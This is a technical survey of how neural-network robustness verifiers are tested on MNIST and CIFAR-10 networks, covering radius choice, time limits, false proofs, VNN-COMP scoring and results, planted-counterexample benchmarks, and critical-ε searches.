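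A radius of 0.012 is a mild test on MNIST. It lets each pixel change by about three grey levels out of 255. König and colleagues ran three GPU-based verifiers on 25 MNIST networks with ReLU units, including convolutional ones, using 100 images for each network. Together, the verifiers settled 2,308 of the 2,500 instances, and the network was robust on 2,180 of those, or 94%. Of 2,500 CIFAR-10 instances, they settled 2,364, and the network was robust on only 102, or 4%. At this radius, nearly every settled MNIST instance is robust and nearly every settled CIFAR-10 instance is not, so there are few images in either dataset on which two networks can differ.

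A larger radius can also reverse the networks' ranking. In the per-class study, relu_4_1024 has a robust accuracy of 71.9% at ε = 0.04 and net has 40.4%, although net was slightly ahead at ε = 0.012. The choice of denominator matters much less at the larger radius, because most of the difference comes from images that the networks classify correctly when unperturbed.

Searching for critical ε removes the need to choose one radius, but the search still needs a range. Bosman and colleagues stopped at 0.4, which they chose so that every image could be made to fail. A natural upper limit is ε = 0.5, where an attacker can turn any MNIST image into the same uniform grey, because every pixel is at most 0.5 from the middle value. The network gives this grey image a single label, so it can't be robust at 0.5 on images of any other digit.

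*On Integer Programming* instead chooses the radii for each image by running a six-step binary search for the largest radius at which a given method can prove robustness within its time limit. The six radii tried become the test instances. Most of these experiments measure a perturbation by the sum of all pixel changes, so the values can't be compared with the ones above. The search tends to produce instances near the limit of what the method can do, where differences in speed are easiest to see. But the radii depend on the method and time limit used in the search, so they are a poor basis for comparing the robustness of networks.

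### How long a verifier may try

In VNN-COMP, whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each instance, and the limits for one benchmark may total at most six hours. A proposer who wants more images therefore has to give the verifier less time on each. Ladner and colleagues give the example of 100 instances with 3.6 minutes each. Since 2024, verifiers have earned no extra points for finishing faster within the limit.

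König and colleagues and Bosman and colleagues both allowed an hour per query. A search for a critical ε gets an hour for each radius it tries, and the search used for the main results needed about twelve queries per image on the training images. The amount of work done in an hour also depends on the computing resources. König and colleagues gave each CPU query one core and 3 gigabytes of memory, while the per-class study allowed 20 gigabytes. Some queries run out of memory before the hour is up. Of 13,516 queries on the training images, 191 timed out and 131 ended in a memory error.

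The time limit can determine whether a verifier resolves an instance. In *PEREGRiNN* (2020), four of five verifiers found a counterexample for one MNIST image at a radius of 0.05, with ten minutes allowed per query. The fastest took 5 seconds and the slowest 481. With a five-minute limit, the slowest would have left the instance unresolved.

Larger radii usually make this worse, because they leave more ReLU units undecided. In *Accelerating Robustness Verification*, MIPVerify's running time on the network with two layers of 100 units rose from 1,034 seconds at the smallest radius to 8,302 seconds at a radius five times as large. A time limit that hardly matters at 0.012 may therefore leave many cases unresolved at 0.05.

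In a search for critical ε, time-outs can only lower the recorded value. Suppose the verifier proves robustness at 0.031, runs out of time at every radius from 0.033 to 0.039, and finds a counterexample at 0.041. Bosman and colleagues would record 0.031, although the true value could be almost 0.041. Recording the lower value is safe for a single network, but it puts harder-to-verify networks at a disadvantage in comparisons.

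### Why measure training images?

Accuracy on training images is a poor guide to accuracy on new ones, and the same could be true of robustness. Bosman and colleagues measured robustness on both training and test images and saw no significant difference, so they suggest that the training set is sufficient for analysing a network's robustness. That would be convenient, because MNIST has six times as many training images as test images.

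The evidence does not fully support the suggestion. With 100 images in each set, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test at the 5% level detects a difference only if the two cumulative distributions are about 19 percentage points apart at some radius. With 1,000 images in each set, about 6 points are enough. The per-class study had nearly that many, and it found that robustness on training and test images differed significantly for the network net, though not for the other two. Kielhöfer and colleagues define their estimators for test images not used in training, which is safer for predicting how a network will behave on new digits.

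## Can a verifier's verdict on one image be trusted?

Robust accuracy and critical ε both come from verdicts on single images, so they are only as reliable as those verdicts. A verdict of "not robust" is easy to check because it comes with a counterexample, an altered version of the image that the network should mislabel. Anyone can check that no pixel differs from the original by more than ε, then run the network on the altered image to see whether the label is wrong. Running net_256x2 once takes about 270,000 multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

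A false counterexample is easy to catch by running the network on it. A verdict of "robust" is harder to check because it covers every image in the ball, and a failed search for counterexamples doesn't confirm it. A false claim of robustness can therefore go unnoticed for years.

In a search for critical ε, this means only the upper limit is easy to check. Suppose a search ends with a claim of robustness at 0.031 and a counterexample at 0.033. Running the network on the counterexample confirms that critical ε is below 0.033, but the lower limit depends entirely on the verifier.

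### Where wrong verdicts come from

The most obvious cause of a wrong verdict is a programming error. Agate, a new tool in the 2026 competition, had a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, and many of them were invalid. That kind of bug shows up as soon as someone checks the output. A bug in the bound calculation is more dangerous, because a verifier whose bounds are too tight appears to prove more instances and looks better than its rivals.

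Many verifiers also pass part of the work to a general-purpose optimisation solver. Solvers accept small violations of the constraints, typically around one millionth. This usually makes the set of allowed points slightly too large, which is more likely to produce a false counterexample than a false proof. But solver errors can also produce false proofs. In 2023 the verifier Marabou reported every instance of a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image classifier, as robust, but the result was unsound. Brix and colleagues explain that the solver Gurobi could report that no counterexample existed on instances where one was expected.

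Rounding is another source of error. Computers store most numbers to a fixed number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Take a computer that keeps three significant digits, and let one label's score be

100 + 0.4 + 0.4 − 100

Suppose a computer rounds each result to three significant digits and calculates the correct label's score as 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 − 100. The exact answer is 0.8. Working from left to right, the computer rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and ends with 0. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, rounds 100.8 to 101, and ends with 1. If the other label's score is 0.5, the first order gives the wrong label and the second gives the right one. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic would prove that the correct label wins by 0.3, even though a computer adding from left to right would choose the wrong label.

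Ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers keep about seven digits, and each operation has a relative error of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸. In the worst case, a first-layer unit that adds 784 products can accumulate an error of roughly 0.005% of the combined size of its terms. The error is usually much smaller because rounding errors partly cancel.

The effect on robustness figures is tiny. Suppose the gap between the two highest scores is 5 on the original image and shrinks steadily to 0 at a radius of 0.03. An error of 0.0001 in the gap then shifts critical ε by

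0.0001 × 0.03 / 5 = 0.0000006

The robust accuracy of net falls from 94.8% at ε = 0.012 to 40.4% at ε = 0.04, or about two percentage points for each 0.001. At that rate, a shift of 0.0000006 in every critical ε would change the verdict on fewer than one image in 50,000. Rounding inside the verifier could also change verdicts, since a proof takes far more operations than running the network once, but only where the proof succeeds by a very small margin. Researchers have shown that networks can be built to mislead verifiers through rounding, but there is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce them.

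A verifier can avoid false proofs from rounding by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers say that their tool, which came third in 2026, is sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU. But for larger ReLU networks it uses a GPU, like most of the leading tools.

A larger risk for the MNIST networks is that the verifier analyses a different network from the one people run. If someone rebuilds an ERAN network without the ReLU that seems to follow its ten scores, or gives nn pixels on the wrong scale, the proofs may be correct but apply to the wrong function. Such a mistake can change many verdicts at once. Running both versions on the 10,000 test images and comparing their scores would expose most of these mismatches.

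### How VNN-COMP settles disagreements

VNN-COMP gives a tool 10 points for a correct answer, nothing for an unresolved instance, and −150 points for a wrong answer, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess has more than a 93.75% chance of counting as correct. When a counterexample decides a disagreement between tools, the organisers check it by recomputing the network's outputs with a standard program, ONNX Runtime, and ignore the outputs reported with it.

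Until 2026 the check allowed small violations of the constraints, which could make two contradictory answers both count as correct. In the two-pixel example from the first section, the critical ε is 0.15, so the network is robust at ε = 0.1499. The image (0.4499, 0.3501) gets the wrong label and lies 0.1501 from the original, just outside the ball. If the checker lets pixels exceed ε by 0.0002, it accepts this image as a counterexample, even though the property holds.

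Ladner and colleagues describe the new rule, which requires a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the permitted region. If its recomputed scores violate the property exactly, the counterexample counts as correct and can be used to penalise tools that reported "robust". If the scores miss by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still gets its points, but the other tools lose nothing. The organisers acknowledge that this doesn't settle every borderline case, because ONNX Runtime also rounds, and a different version or processor could give a different answer.

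The table shows the 2026 regular track results. The last column covers the three benchmarks that include MNIST networks: the 7x250 networks, the Relusplitter networks and the slanted digits.

| Tool | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Wrong answers on benchmarks with MNIST networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | 0 |
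| Bright | 2,048 | 0 | 0 |
| NNV | 1,991 | 0 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | 0 |
| n2v | 1,677 | 0 | 0 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | 7 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | 0 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | 0 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 | 115 |

Without Agate, the tools gave 24,126 correct answers and 180 wrong ones, an error rate of 0.7%. Wrong answers include missing and invalid counterexamples as well as false claims of robustness. NeuralSAT and nnenum gave 140 of the wrong answers on a single benchmark, whose networks classify sentences. These networks are fully connected and have one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units, so verifiers can be wrong even on small, simple networks.

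On the three benchmarks with MNIST networks, the tools other than Agate gave 2,715 correct answers and 7 wrong ones (0.3% wrong). Two of these benchmarks also contain other networks, and the published results don't separate them. ACT made all seven errors on the third, the slanted-digit benchmark, which uses only MNIST. Six other tools solved all 72 instances there, of which 64 were robust and 8 were not, and ACT was wrong on seven of those eight.

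Vibecheck's clean record is notable because its developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with an AI programming assistant, Claude Code. But a clean record is limited evidence that a tool's verdicts are correct, because the organisers can detect a false claim of robustness only if another tool finds a counterexample. The competition credited SobolBox with 204 correct "robust" verdicts and recorded only two wrong answers, even though SobolBox doesn't prove robustness. It samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and reports "robust" if it finds no violation. Its developer says these verdicts are not proofs, though most or all of the 204 may be true.

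ACT's result on vision transformers raises a similar problem. ACT reported all 200 instances as robust and received full marks, on the same benchmark where Marabou had failed in 2023. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them robust, and no tool found a counterexample to any of the other 77. The benchmark's designers had removed most instances with counterexamples in advance, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. The competition therefore provides no way to tell whether all of ACT's answers are right.

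### Networks with planted counterexamples

One way around this problem is to test verifiers on instances known to have counterexamples. *SoundnessBench* does this with 26 small networks trained on random data with two labels. Four are fully connected, with ten inputs each. The others include convolutional networks and vision transformers.

For each network, the developers chose ten inputs and planted a counterexample near each one. They picked a random point close to a corner of the ball, with every coordinate shifted by between 98% and 100% of ε, and trained the network to give it the wrong label. At the same time, they used adversarial training to make the network give the correct label elsewhere in the ball. These aims conflict, so the training needed two adjustments:

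- The wrong label only had to win by a margin of 0.01, because a larger margin made the planted point easier for attacks to find.
- Each training step used the attacks from the last 300 rounds as well as the newest one, so that the network would not lose its resistance to earlier attacks.

The developers then ran strong attacks on the finished networks and discarded every planted counterexample that the attacks found, which left 206 of the 260. They also included 260 ordinary instances, so that people building a verifier couldn't assume that every instance had a counterexample.

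The benchmark exposed false proofs by three verifiers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on convolutional networks with average pooling, a step that replaces each small patch of an image with its mean. Both calculate bounds with the library auto_LiRPA, which wrongly treated the patches as never overlapping. In its usual mode, α,β-CROWN "proved" all nine instances with hidden counterexamples on one of these networks. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. The 2023 version of Marabou failed on a network with tanh units and on both vision transformers, with 29 false proofs on 30 instances. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou produced no false proofs, but neither could run the vision transformers.

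The pooling bug also shows that agreement between two tools is weak evidence if they share code. Here, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT could have confirmed each other's false proofs.

None of the verifiers gave a false proof on the fully connected networks, which had 31 hidden counterexamples. This is reassuring for MNIST, but the test can miss bugs. In a separate experiment, *SoundnessBench* deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by shrinking the input ball and the bounds inside the network. The broken verifiers gave no false proofs on the four convolutional networks tested until the reduction reached between 26% and 50%, so a bug that made all bounds 10% too tight would have gone unnoticed. One likely reason is that the networks are hard to verify, so a faulty verifier often reaches the 100-second time limit before it completes even a false proof.

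VNN-COMP has since adopted a version of the benchmark. In 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, every instance had a counterexample, so a developer who knew this could have avoided penalties by never reporting "robust". The 2026 version has 60 instances, and the best tools proved 14 of them robust. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 others and Vibecheck for 39, so the planted counterexamples were no longer well hidden from either tool. When a tool finds the counterexample, we can't learn from that instance whether the tool would otherwise have produced a false proof. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed this benchmark, but their tool still gave one wrong answer on it, and NeuralSAT gave eight.

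Another 2026 benchmark, SAT ReLU, has known answers of both kinds and uses fully connected ReLU networks. Its designer, Edoardo Manino, starts from logical formulas whose variables can be true (1) or false (0). Each formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and half of the 100 formulas can be satisfied. A ReLU unit can test a clause. For this one,

max(0, c − a − b)

is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Further units rule out inputs between 0 and 1. The resulting network has a counterexample exactly when the formula can be satisfied. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 instances correctly. CORA made one error and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, made fourteen. These networks have a single hidden layer and at most 100 inputs, so the result supports the correctness of the basic ReLU code but says little about rounding in deeper networks.

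### Proofs that a second program can check

A more direct solution is for the verifier to write down its proof so that a separate, much simpler program can check it. In the two-pixel example at ε = 0.14, the proof would consist of the split on h₂ and the calculation of the smallest gap in each case, 0.02 and 0.22.

The checker confirms that the two cases cover every possibility and that each calculation is right. It can use exact fractions to avoid rounding, and it doesn't depend on how the verifier found the split. A proof for a real network may need many thousands of cases, so writing, storing and checking it takes extra time.

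Some verifiers already produce proofs, but *SoundnessBench* points out that each approach is tied to a particular verifier and can't test most of the others. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs of robustness as a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP. Until then, a check that takes less computation can catch some bugs. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and compares the values of its units with the calculated bounds. A value outside its bounds proves that the bounds are wrong, but they may be wrong even if no such value turns up. Even a checked proof would apply to the network described in the file and not necessarily to the program that someone runs.

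### When the counterexample looks like another digit

Even a valid counterexample may not show a real mistake. If a 0 is so badly written that it could also be a 6, a network that changes its answer from 0 to 6 has arguably not made a mistake. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues measured how often this happens in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025). They used three networks, almost certainly net_256x2, net_256x4 and net_256x6 from the table of twelve, and ran α,β-CROWN on 1,000 random MNIST images at ε = 0.03 and ε = 0.05.

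Nine other MNIST classifiers from ERAN served as a substitute for a human expert, because checking thousands of counterexamples by hand would have taken too long. The tested network's label for a counterexample counted as defensible if at least three of the nine gave the same label. By this standard, 190 of the 3,320 counterexamples (5.7%) were not clear errors.

The authors then checked by hand all 695 counterexamples for net_256x2 at ε = 0.03. The nine classifiers had marked 48 as defensible, and the authors agreed with 35 of these. They also found another 44 that the classifiers had missed. That makes 79 defensible labels out of 695, or 11.4%. (The study gives 12.86%, which does not match its own counts.)

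A verifier normally stops at the first counterexample it finds, and the same ball may contain another that is clearly a mistake. It would therefore be wrong to raise robust accuracy by eight percentage points, from 294 to 373 of the 993 images with results. To check for such counterexamples, Afzal and colleagues reran the search, allowing the network to give any label that at least three of the nine classifiers had given the original image. The number of robust images for net_256x2 rose only from 294 to 307, or from 29.6% to 30.9%. At ε = 0.05 it rose from 96 to 103. The share of robust images for the other two networks rose by two points or less, but that comparison is less reliable because the number of images differed between the two runs.

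At ε = 0.03, a pixel can change by fewer than eight of 255 grey levels. A change that small can hardly turn a clear 0 into a 6, so most of the ambiguity must already be in the original handwriting. Labelling also takes judgement, and the authors did the manual checks themselves rather than asking independent readers. Still, a correction of one or two percentage points is far larger than the rounding effect estimated above, and it would apply even if every verifier were sound.

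## What do comparisons of verifiers on these networks show?

A verifier that never gives a wrong verdict can still distort a robustness figure by leaving instances unresolved. In a January 2024 study, König and colleagues compared eight complete verifiers on their collection of 79 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with a one-hour limit per query. The experiments took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

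The comparison used every verifier's default settings, as someone who downloads a tool would probably do. In the annual competition, by contrast, developers can adjust their tools to the benchmarks beforehand.

Twenty-five of the MNIST networks, some of them convolutional, use ReLU units without max pooling (keeping only the largest value in each patch of an image). The table shows how many of each dataset's 2,500 instances each verifier solved at ε = 0.012. An instance counts as solved if the verifier either proved robustness or reported a counterexample.

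| Verifier | Runs on | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 | 1,828 |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 | 1,639 |
| VeriNet | CPU | 1,799 | 841 |
| nnenum | CPU | 1,754 | 76 |
| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 | 2,332 |
| Marabou | CPU | 1,001 | 400 |
| Neurify | CPU | 871 | 915 |
| BaBSB | CPU | 358 | 307 |

### Why instances stayed unsolved

These counts depend on whether a verifier can run on a given network as well as on how good its method is. BaDNB came fifth on MNIST, but it never ran out of time. It solved 1,188 instances and stopped with an error on the other 1,312, either because it didn't support the network's structure or for unspecified technical reasons. β-CROWN, now known as α,β-CROWN, failed on 253 instances, and only two of those were time-outs. Neurify returned errors on 1,000 instances, mostly because it couldn't read the image format that some of the networks expect.

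Other verifiers did run out of time or memory. VeriNet timed out on 697 instances, and nnenum used up its 3 gigabytes of memory on 746. With ten times as much memory, nnenum solved 1,833 instances instead of 1,754 and timed out on the rest.

β-CROWN needed very little of its hour. Its published average is 96 seconds, but this covers all 2,308 instances that at least one GPU verifier solved, and it counts a full hour for each of the 61 that β-CROWN missed. The average for the instances it did solve is therefore roughly

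(2,308 × 96 − 61 × 3,600) / 2,247 ≈ 1 second

In a separate analysis, König and colleagues cut the GPU time limit to about 77 seconds, so that a query would cost no more than an hour of CPU time. β-CROWN still solved 2,245 instances, two fewer than under the longer limit.

### Marginal contribution and Shapley value

A verifier that solves few instances may still be useful if the others can't solve them. One way to measure this is marginal contribution, the number of instances that would become unsolved if one verifier were removed from a set:

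marginal contribution of v = (instances solved by the whole set) − (instances solved by the set without v)

The three GPU verifiers provide an example. The published totals for MNIST are enough to work out how their solved instances overlap:

| Solved by | Instances |
|---|---|
| all three | 948 |
| β-CROWN and MN-BaB only | 1,102 |
| β-CROWN and BaDNB only | 197 |
| MN-BaB and BaDNB only | 35 |
| MN-BaB only | 18 |
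| BaDNB only | 8 |
| β-CROWN only | 0 |

MN-BaB has a marginal contribution of 18 and BaDNB of 8. β-CROWN solved the most instances, but its marginal contribution is 0 because at least one of the other two verifiers also solved each of those instances.

Marginal contribution can be misleading when verifiers are similar. If two of them solve exactly the same instances, both score zero, even though removing both could be a serious loss. The Shapley value avoids this by adding the verifiers to an empty set one at a time, counting how many new instances each one solves, and averaging over every possible order. If BaDNB comes first, it gets 1,188; β-CROWN then adds 1,102, and MN-BaB adds the last 18. Averaging over all six orders has the same effect as giving each instance one point and dividing it equally among the verifiers that solved it:

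β-CROWN: 0 + 197/2 + 1,102/2 + 948/3 = 965.5

MN-BaB: 18 + 35/2 + 1,102/2 + 948/3 = 902.5

BaDNB: 8 + 197/2 + 35/2 + 948/3 = 440

The values add up to 2,308, the number of instances the three solved between them. Someone who plans to run a single verifier needs only the plain count. Marginal contribution is more useful to someone who already has the other tools, and the Shapley value is more useful to someone who hasn't decided which tools to combine.

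König and colleagues mostly report both measures as shares of a total, which can make small differences look large. MN-BaB's relative marginal contribution on MNIST is 69%, but that is 18 of 26 instances, and those 18 are less than 1% of all solved instances. BaDNB's 90% on CIFAR-10 is much more meaningful because it represents 250 of the 2,364 solved instances.

The paper concludes that the verifiers complement each other and that running several in parallel can help. On MNIST the gain was small. VeriNet and nnenum, given half an hour each, solved 1,817 instances, compared with 1,799 for VeriNet alone with a full hour.

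### Why the 2022 competition gave a different picture

König and colleagues also applied these measures to the results of the 2022 competition. In the fully connected category, β-CROWN solved every instance that the other two GPU verifiers, MN-BaB and VeriNet, solved, plus 11 more. They think the difference from their own results most likely comes from their larger and more varied benchmark, since the competition used only 17 networks to test local robustness.

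Program errors may explain at least as much. Of the 61 MNIST instances that β-CROWN missed and another GPU verifier solved, at most two were time-outs, so at least 59 were errors. Competition teams see the benchmarks in advance and can fix such errors. If β-CROWN's developers had fixed these, the other GPU verifiers might have solved almost no MNIST instances that β-CROWN missed.

### Larger radii

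König and colleagues repeated the comparison at nine radii from 0.004 to 0.04. VeriNet still solved the most MNIST instances among the CPU verifiers and β-CROWN among the GPU verifiers. Marabou's position changed the most, from far behind most CPU verifiers at small radii to level with or ahead of them at the largest. Over all nine radii, it solved 784 instances that no other CPU verifier solved. On CIFAR-10, the radius affected the comparison much less.

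Marabou's result calls for some caution, because 9,290 of its 9,457 answers were "robust". Marginal contribution counts only the instances that no other tool in the set solved, so no other tool there has confirmed Marabou's answers on those instances.

### What unresolved instances do to a robustness figure

At ε = 0.012, the three GPU verifiers together proved 2,180 of the 2,500 MNIST instances robust, refuted 128 and left 192 open. Depending on how many of the open instances are robust, the true share is between

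2,180 / 2,500 = 87.2% and (2,180 + 192) / 2,500 = 94.9%

The CPU verifiers refuted 169 of the same 2,500 instances, at least 41 more than the GPU verifiers. If those refutations are correct, at most 2,331 instances (93.2%) are robust. Leaving out the open instances would then overestimate robustness, at 2,180 / 2,308 = 94.5%, because it assumes that open instances are robust as often as resolved ones.

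The lower limit is also uncertain. König (2025) reprints the study in the thesis *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* and adds that verifiers sometimes disagree. The study counted those instances as robust because some tools don't output a counterexample by default. The competition uses the opposite rule. The published counts don't show which tool was right, but they suggest at least 28 such disagreements among the CPU verifiers, since BaBSB alone reported 197 counterexamples and the combined total is only 169.

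The choice of verifier can also determine how wide the range is. On the six MNIST networks with tanh units, the GPU verifiers left 281 of 600 instances undecided, so the robust share could be from 48.5% to 95.3%. VeriNet left only 44 undecided, which narrows the range to 87.8% to 95.2%.

Unresolved instances can even reverse the order of two networks. In this invented example, each network has 100 images:

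| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 80 | 85 |
| Not robust | 8 | 13 |
| Unresolved | 12 | 2 |
| Robust share, unresolved left out | 90.9% | 86.7% |
| Robust share, unresolved counted as not robust | 80% | 85% |
| Possible range | 80–92% | 85–87% |

Network A has the higher robustness figure if the unresolved images are left out, but B does if they count as failures. The ranges of possible figures overlap, so these results can't show which network is more robust, even on these 100 images.

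### Rankings since the 2024 study

The study tested versions of the verifiers that are now several years old. The team behind β-CROWN's successor, α,β-CROWN, won the competition for the fourth year running in 2024 (Wyllie, 2024, *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*), and won again in 2025 and 2026. In 2026, α,β-CROWN gave only 56 more correct answers than Vibecheck.

The competition's regular track had 16 benchmarks in 2025. A tool's score on each one is its points as a percentage of the best tool's, so the maximum total is 1,600. Kaulen and colleagues calculated the ranking twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of one millionth, because rounding made some counterexamples work on one computer and fail on another.

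| Tool | Benchmarks entered | Score, no tolerance | Score, small tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 16 | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 |
| PyRAT | 15 | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 |
| CORA | 14 | 987.2 | 954.6 |
| NNV | 15 | 796.4 | 697.3 |
| nnenum | 11 | 740.3 | 740.8 |
| SobolBox | 9 | 593.3 | 529.0 |

The first four places are the same in both versions, but nnenum ranks above NNV only when the small tolerance applies. With no tolerance, NNV came first on a benchmark of CIFAR-100 images (small colour photographs in 100 classes) by reporting 190 of 200 instances as robust. α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29 of the 200, so their results must have conflicted on at least 19 instances. With the tolerance, NNV's total number of wrong answers rises from 0 to 19.

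A tool also adds nothing to its total on benchmarks it doesn't enter, which partly explains nnenum's low place. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose four of the 16 benchmarks, though this needn't be an advantage. CORA's developers also supplied a benchmark, and their tool came fourth on it.

### Do MNIST networks still separate the best verifiers?

The fully connected 7x250 networks from CORA's developers are the networks in the 2025 regular track most like the older MNIST networks, but the published results combine MNIST with the two other datasets. The table compares these results with those on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, which uses residual networks (convolutional networks with connections that skip layers). The table omits NNV because of the contradictions described above.

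| Tool | Fully connected, 180 instances | CIFAR-100, 200 instances |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 153 | 129 |
| NeuralSAT | 152 | 112 |
| PyRAT | 148 | 86 |
| CORA | 143 | 10 |
| nnenum | 23 | not entered |

The fully connected and slanted-digit benchmarks can still expose a weak tool, but they hardly distinguish the leaders. On the fully connected networks, the top four tools are only ten instances apart. On the slanted-digit benchmark in 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved all 72 instances, and PyRAT solved 71.

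Good results on small fully connected networks are also a poor guide to results on larger convolutional ones. CORA solved 93% as many instances as α,β-CROWN on the first benchmark but only 8% as many on CIFAR-100, which its designers made harder by removing the instances that a basic method could prove. In König and colleagues' analysis of the 2022 results, nnenum solved 411 instances in the fully connected category, close to β-CROWN's 448, but only 81 on convolutional and residual networks, where β-CROWN solved 312.

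A verifier that does poorly on MNIST can still do well elsewhere. In the 2024 study, BaDNB went from fifth place on MNIST to first on CIFAR-10, while nnenum fell from fourth to last. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.43, where 1 would mean identical orders and about 0 would mean unrelated ones. With only eight verifiers, a value that high could easily arise by chance. Software support accounts for part of the difference, since every CPU verifier stopped with an error on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 CIFAR-10 instances. Neurify solved 915 of the 1,100 instances that it ran without an error.

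Results don't even carry over reliably between fully connected networks. In 2025 nnenum solved all 186 instances of a benchmark for aircraft collision avoidance, whose networks have five inputs and 300 units. On the 7x250 networks, it solved 23 of 180.

Even the best tool can leave a wide range of possible robustness figures for networks of this size. α,β-CROWN proved 22 of those 180 instances robust, found counterexamples for 131 and left 27 unresolved within the benchmark's short time limits. Based on these results alone, the robust share could be anywhere from 12% to 27%.

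## How robust is each network when every image gets its own limit?

At a fixed radius of 0.012, an image that fails at 0.013 counts the same as one that fails only at 0.2. To measure this difference, Bosman and colleagues searched for the critical ε of each image and published the results for the twelve fully connected networks in 2025. They ran 1,147 searches on training images and 1,154 on test images. Each search covered 200 radii, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. A network's robustness distribution is the set of critical ε values found for its images.

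### Searching with two queries at once

Ordinary binary search tests one radius at a time, so a single slow query holds up everything after it. The study instead used k-binary search, a method that Cicalese and colleagues developed for searches in which answers arrive late or not at all. It runs k queries on the same image at once, each at a different radius. With k = 2 it works as follows:

1. Divide the open radii into three equal parts and start a query at each of the two dividing points.
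2. When a query returns a proof, close all smaller radii, because the network must be robust there too. When it returns a counterexample, close all larger radii. If the other query is at a closed radius, cancel it.
3. If the other query is still useful, let it run and start a new one near the middle of the remaining range.
4. Stop when there is a proof at one radius and a counterexample at the next.

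Here is an invented search for an image with a critical ε of 0.032. The third column gives the radii of the two running queries.

| Step | Open radii | Queries | First answer | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001–0.399 | 0.133 and 0.267 | counterexample at 0.133 | cancel 0.267 |
| 2 | 0.001–0.131 | 0.045 and 0.089 | counterexample at 0.045 | cancel 0.089 |
| 3 | 0.001–0.043 | 0.015 and 0.029 | proof at 0.029 | cancel 0.015 |
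| 4 | 0.031–0.043 | 0.035 and 0.039 | counterexample at 0.039 | keep 0.035, start 0.033 |
| 5 | 0.031–0.037 | 0.033 and 0.035 | counterexample at 0.033 | cancel 0.035 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.031 | proof at 0.031 | record 0.031 |

The search started ten queries, cancelled four and used the answers to the other six. Real searches cancelled a smaller share, about 15% of queries at k = 2. One likely reason is that the easier query tends to finish first. A counterexample at a large radius is usually quick to find, but it doesn't show whether one exists at a smaller radius.

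If a query times out, the search has to try other radii around the one it tested. The longest search at k = 2 took 19 queries, and the longest ordinary binary search took 74.

### What the searches cost

Bosman and colleagues compared five values of k on the training images. They ran each query on one CPU core, using a branch-and-bound verifier.

| Queries at once (k) | Average queries per image | CPU hours per image | Elapsed hours per image |
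|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 18.3 | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 28.5 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 22.5 | 4.3 | 1.6 |

They chose k = 2, which needed the fewest queries. Compared with ordinary binary search, it cut the elapsed time per image by about 31% but used 25% more CPU time. The shorter wait is worth the extra CPU time for someone who needs one result. Someone with hundreds of images and a fixed number of cores may do better running ordinary binary search on several images at once. Two cores working on separate images would finish two in 2.7 hours, or one every 1.4 hours, compared with one every 1.9 hours at k = 2.

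This calculation assumes that the k = 1 figures are typical, which is uncertain. In those runs, 39% of queries ended in a memory error, compared with 1% at k = 2, although a single query should have had more memory available. Queries that fail early use little CPU time, so they could make k = 1 appear to need less computation than it does. The study reports that all five settings eventually gave the same critical ε values.

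Of the 8,132 CPU hours that the searches at k = 2 took in all, net_256x2 needed only 86 and net_256x4 needed 1,022.

A network's size explains only part of this variation. The network net has five times as many ReLU units as relu_3_100 but needed about a third of the CPU time. Across the twelve networks, CPU time has a rank correlation of about 0.94 with mean critical ε on training images, compared with 0.65 with the number of ReLU units. More robust networks take longer to measure because a search spends most of its queries near the critical ε, and more units are undecided at larger radii.

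In 61 searches, time-outs or errors left a wider gap between the largest radius with a proof of robustness and the smallest radius with a counterexample. These searches were spread unevenly across the networks. The study reports such a gap on 18 of 93 images for relu_4_1024, so the values recorded for that network probably understate its robustness more than those for most other networks do.

### The twelve networks compared

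The table orders the networks by mean critical ε on the training images. It leaves out misclassified images. (The image counts add up to three fewer than the totals in the study's text.)

| Network | Images, training / test | Lowest ε*, training | Lowest ε*, test | Mean ε*, training | Mean ε*, test | CPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| relu_4_1024 | 93 / 97 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.073 | 0.068 | 932 |
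| relu_9_200 | 95 / 97 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.072 | 0.067 | 953 |
| net_256x4 | 98 / 99 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.072 | 0.067 | 1,022 |
| net_256x6 | 97 / 98 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.071 | 0.064 | 948 |
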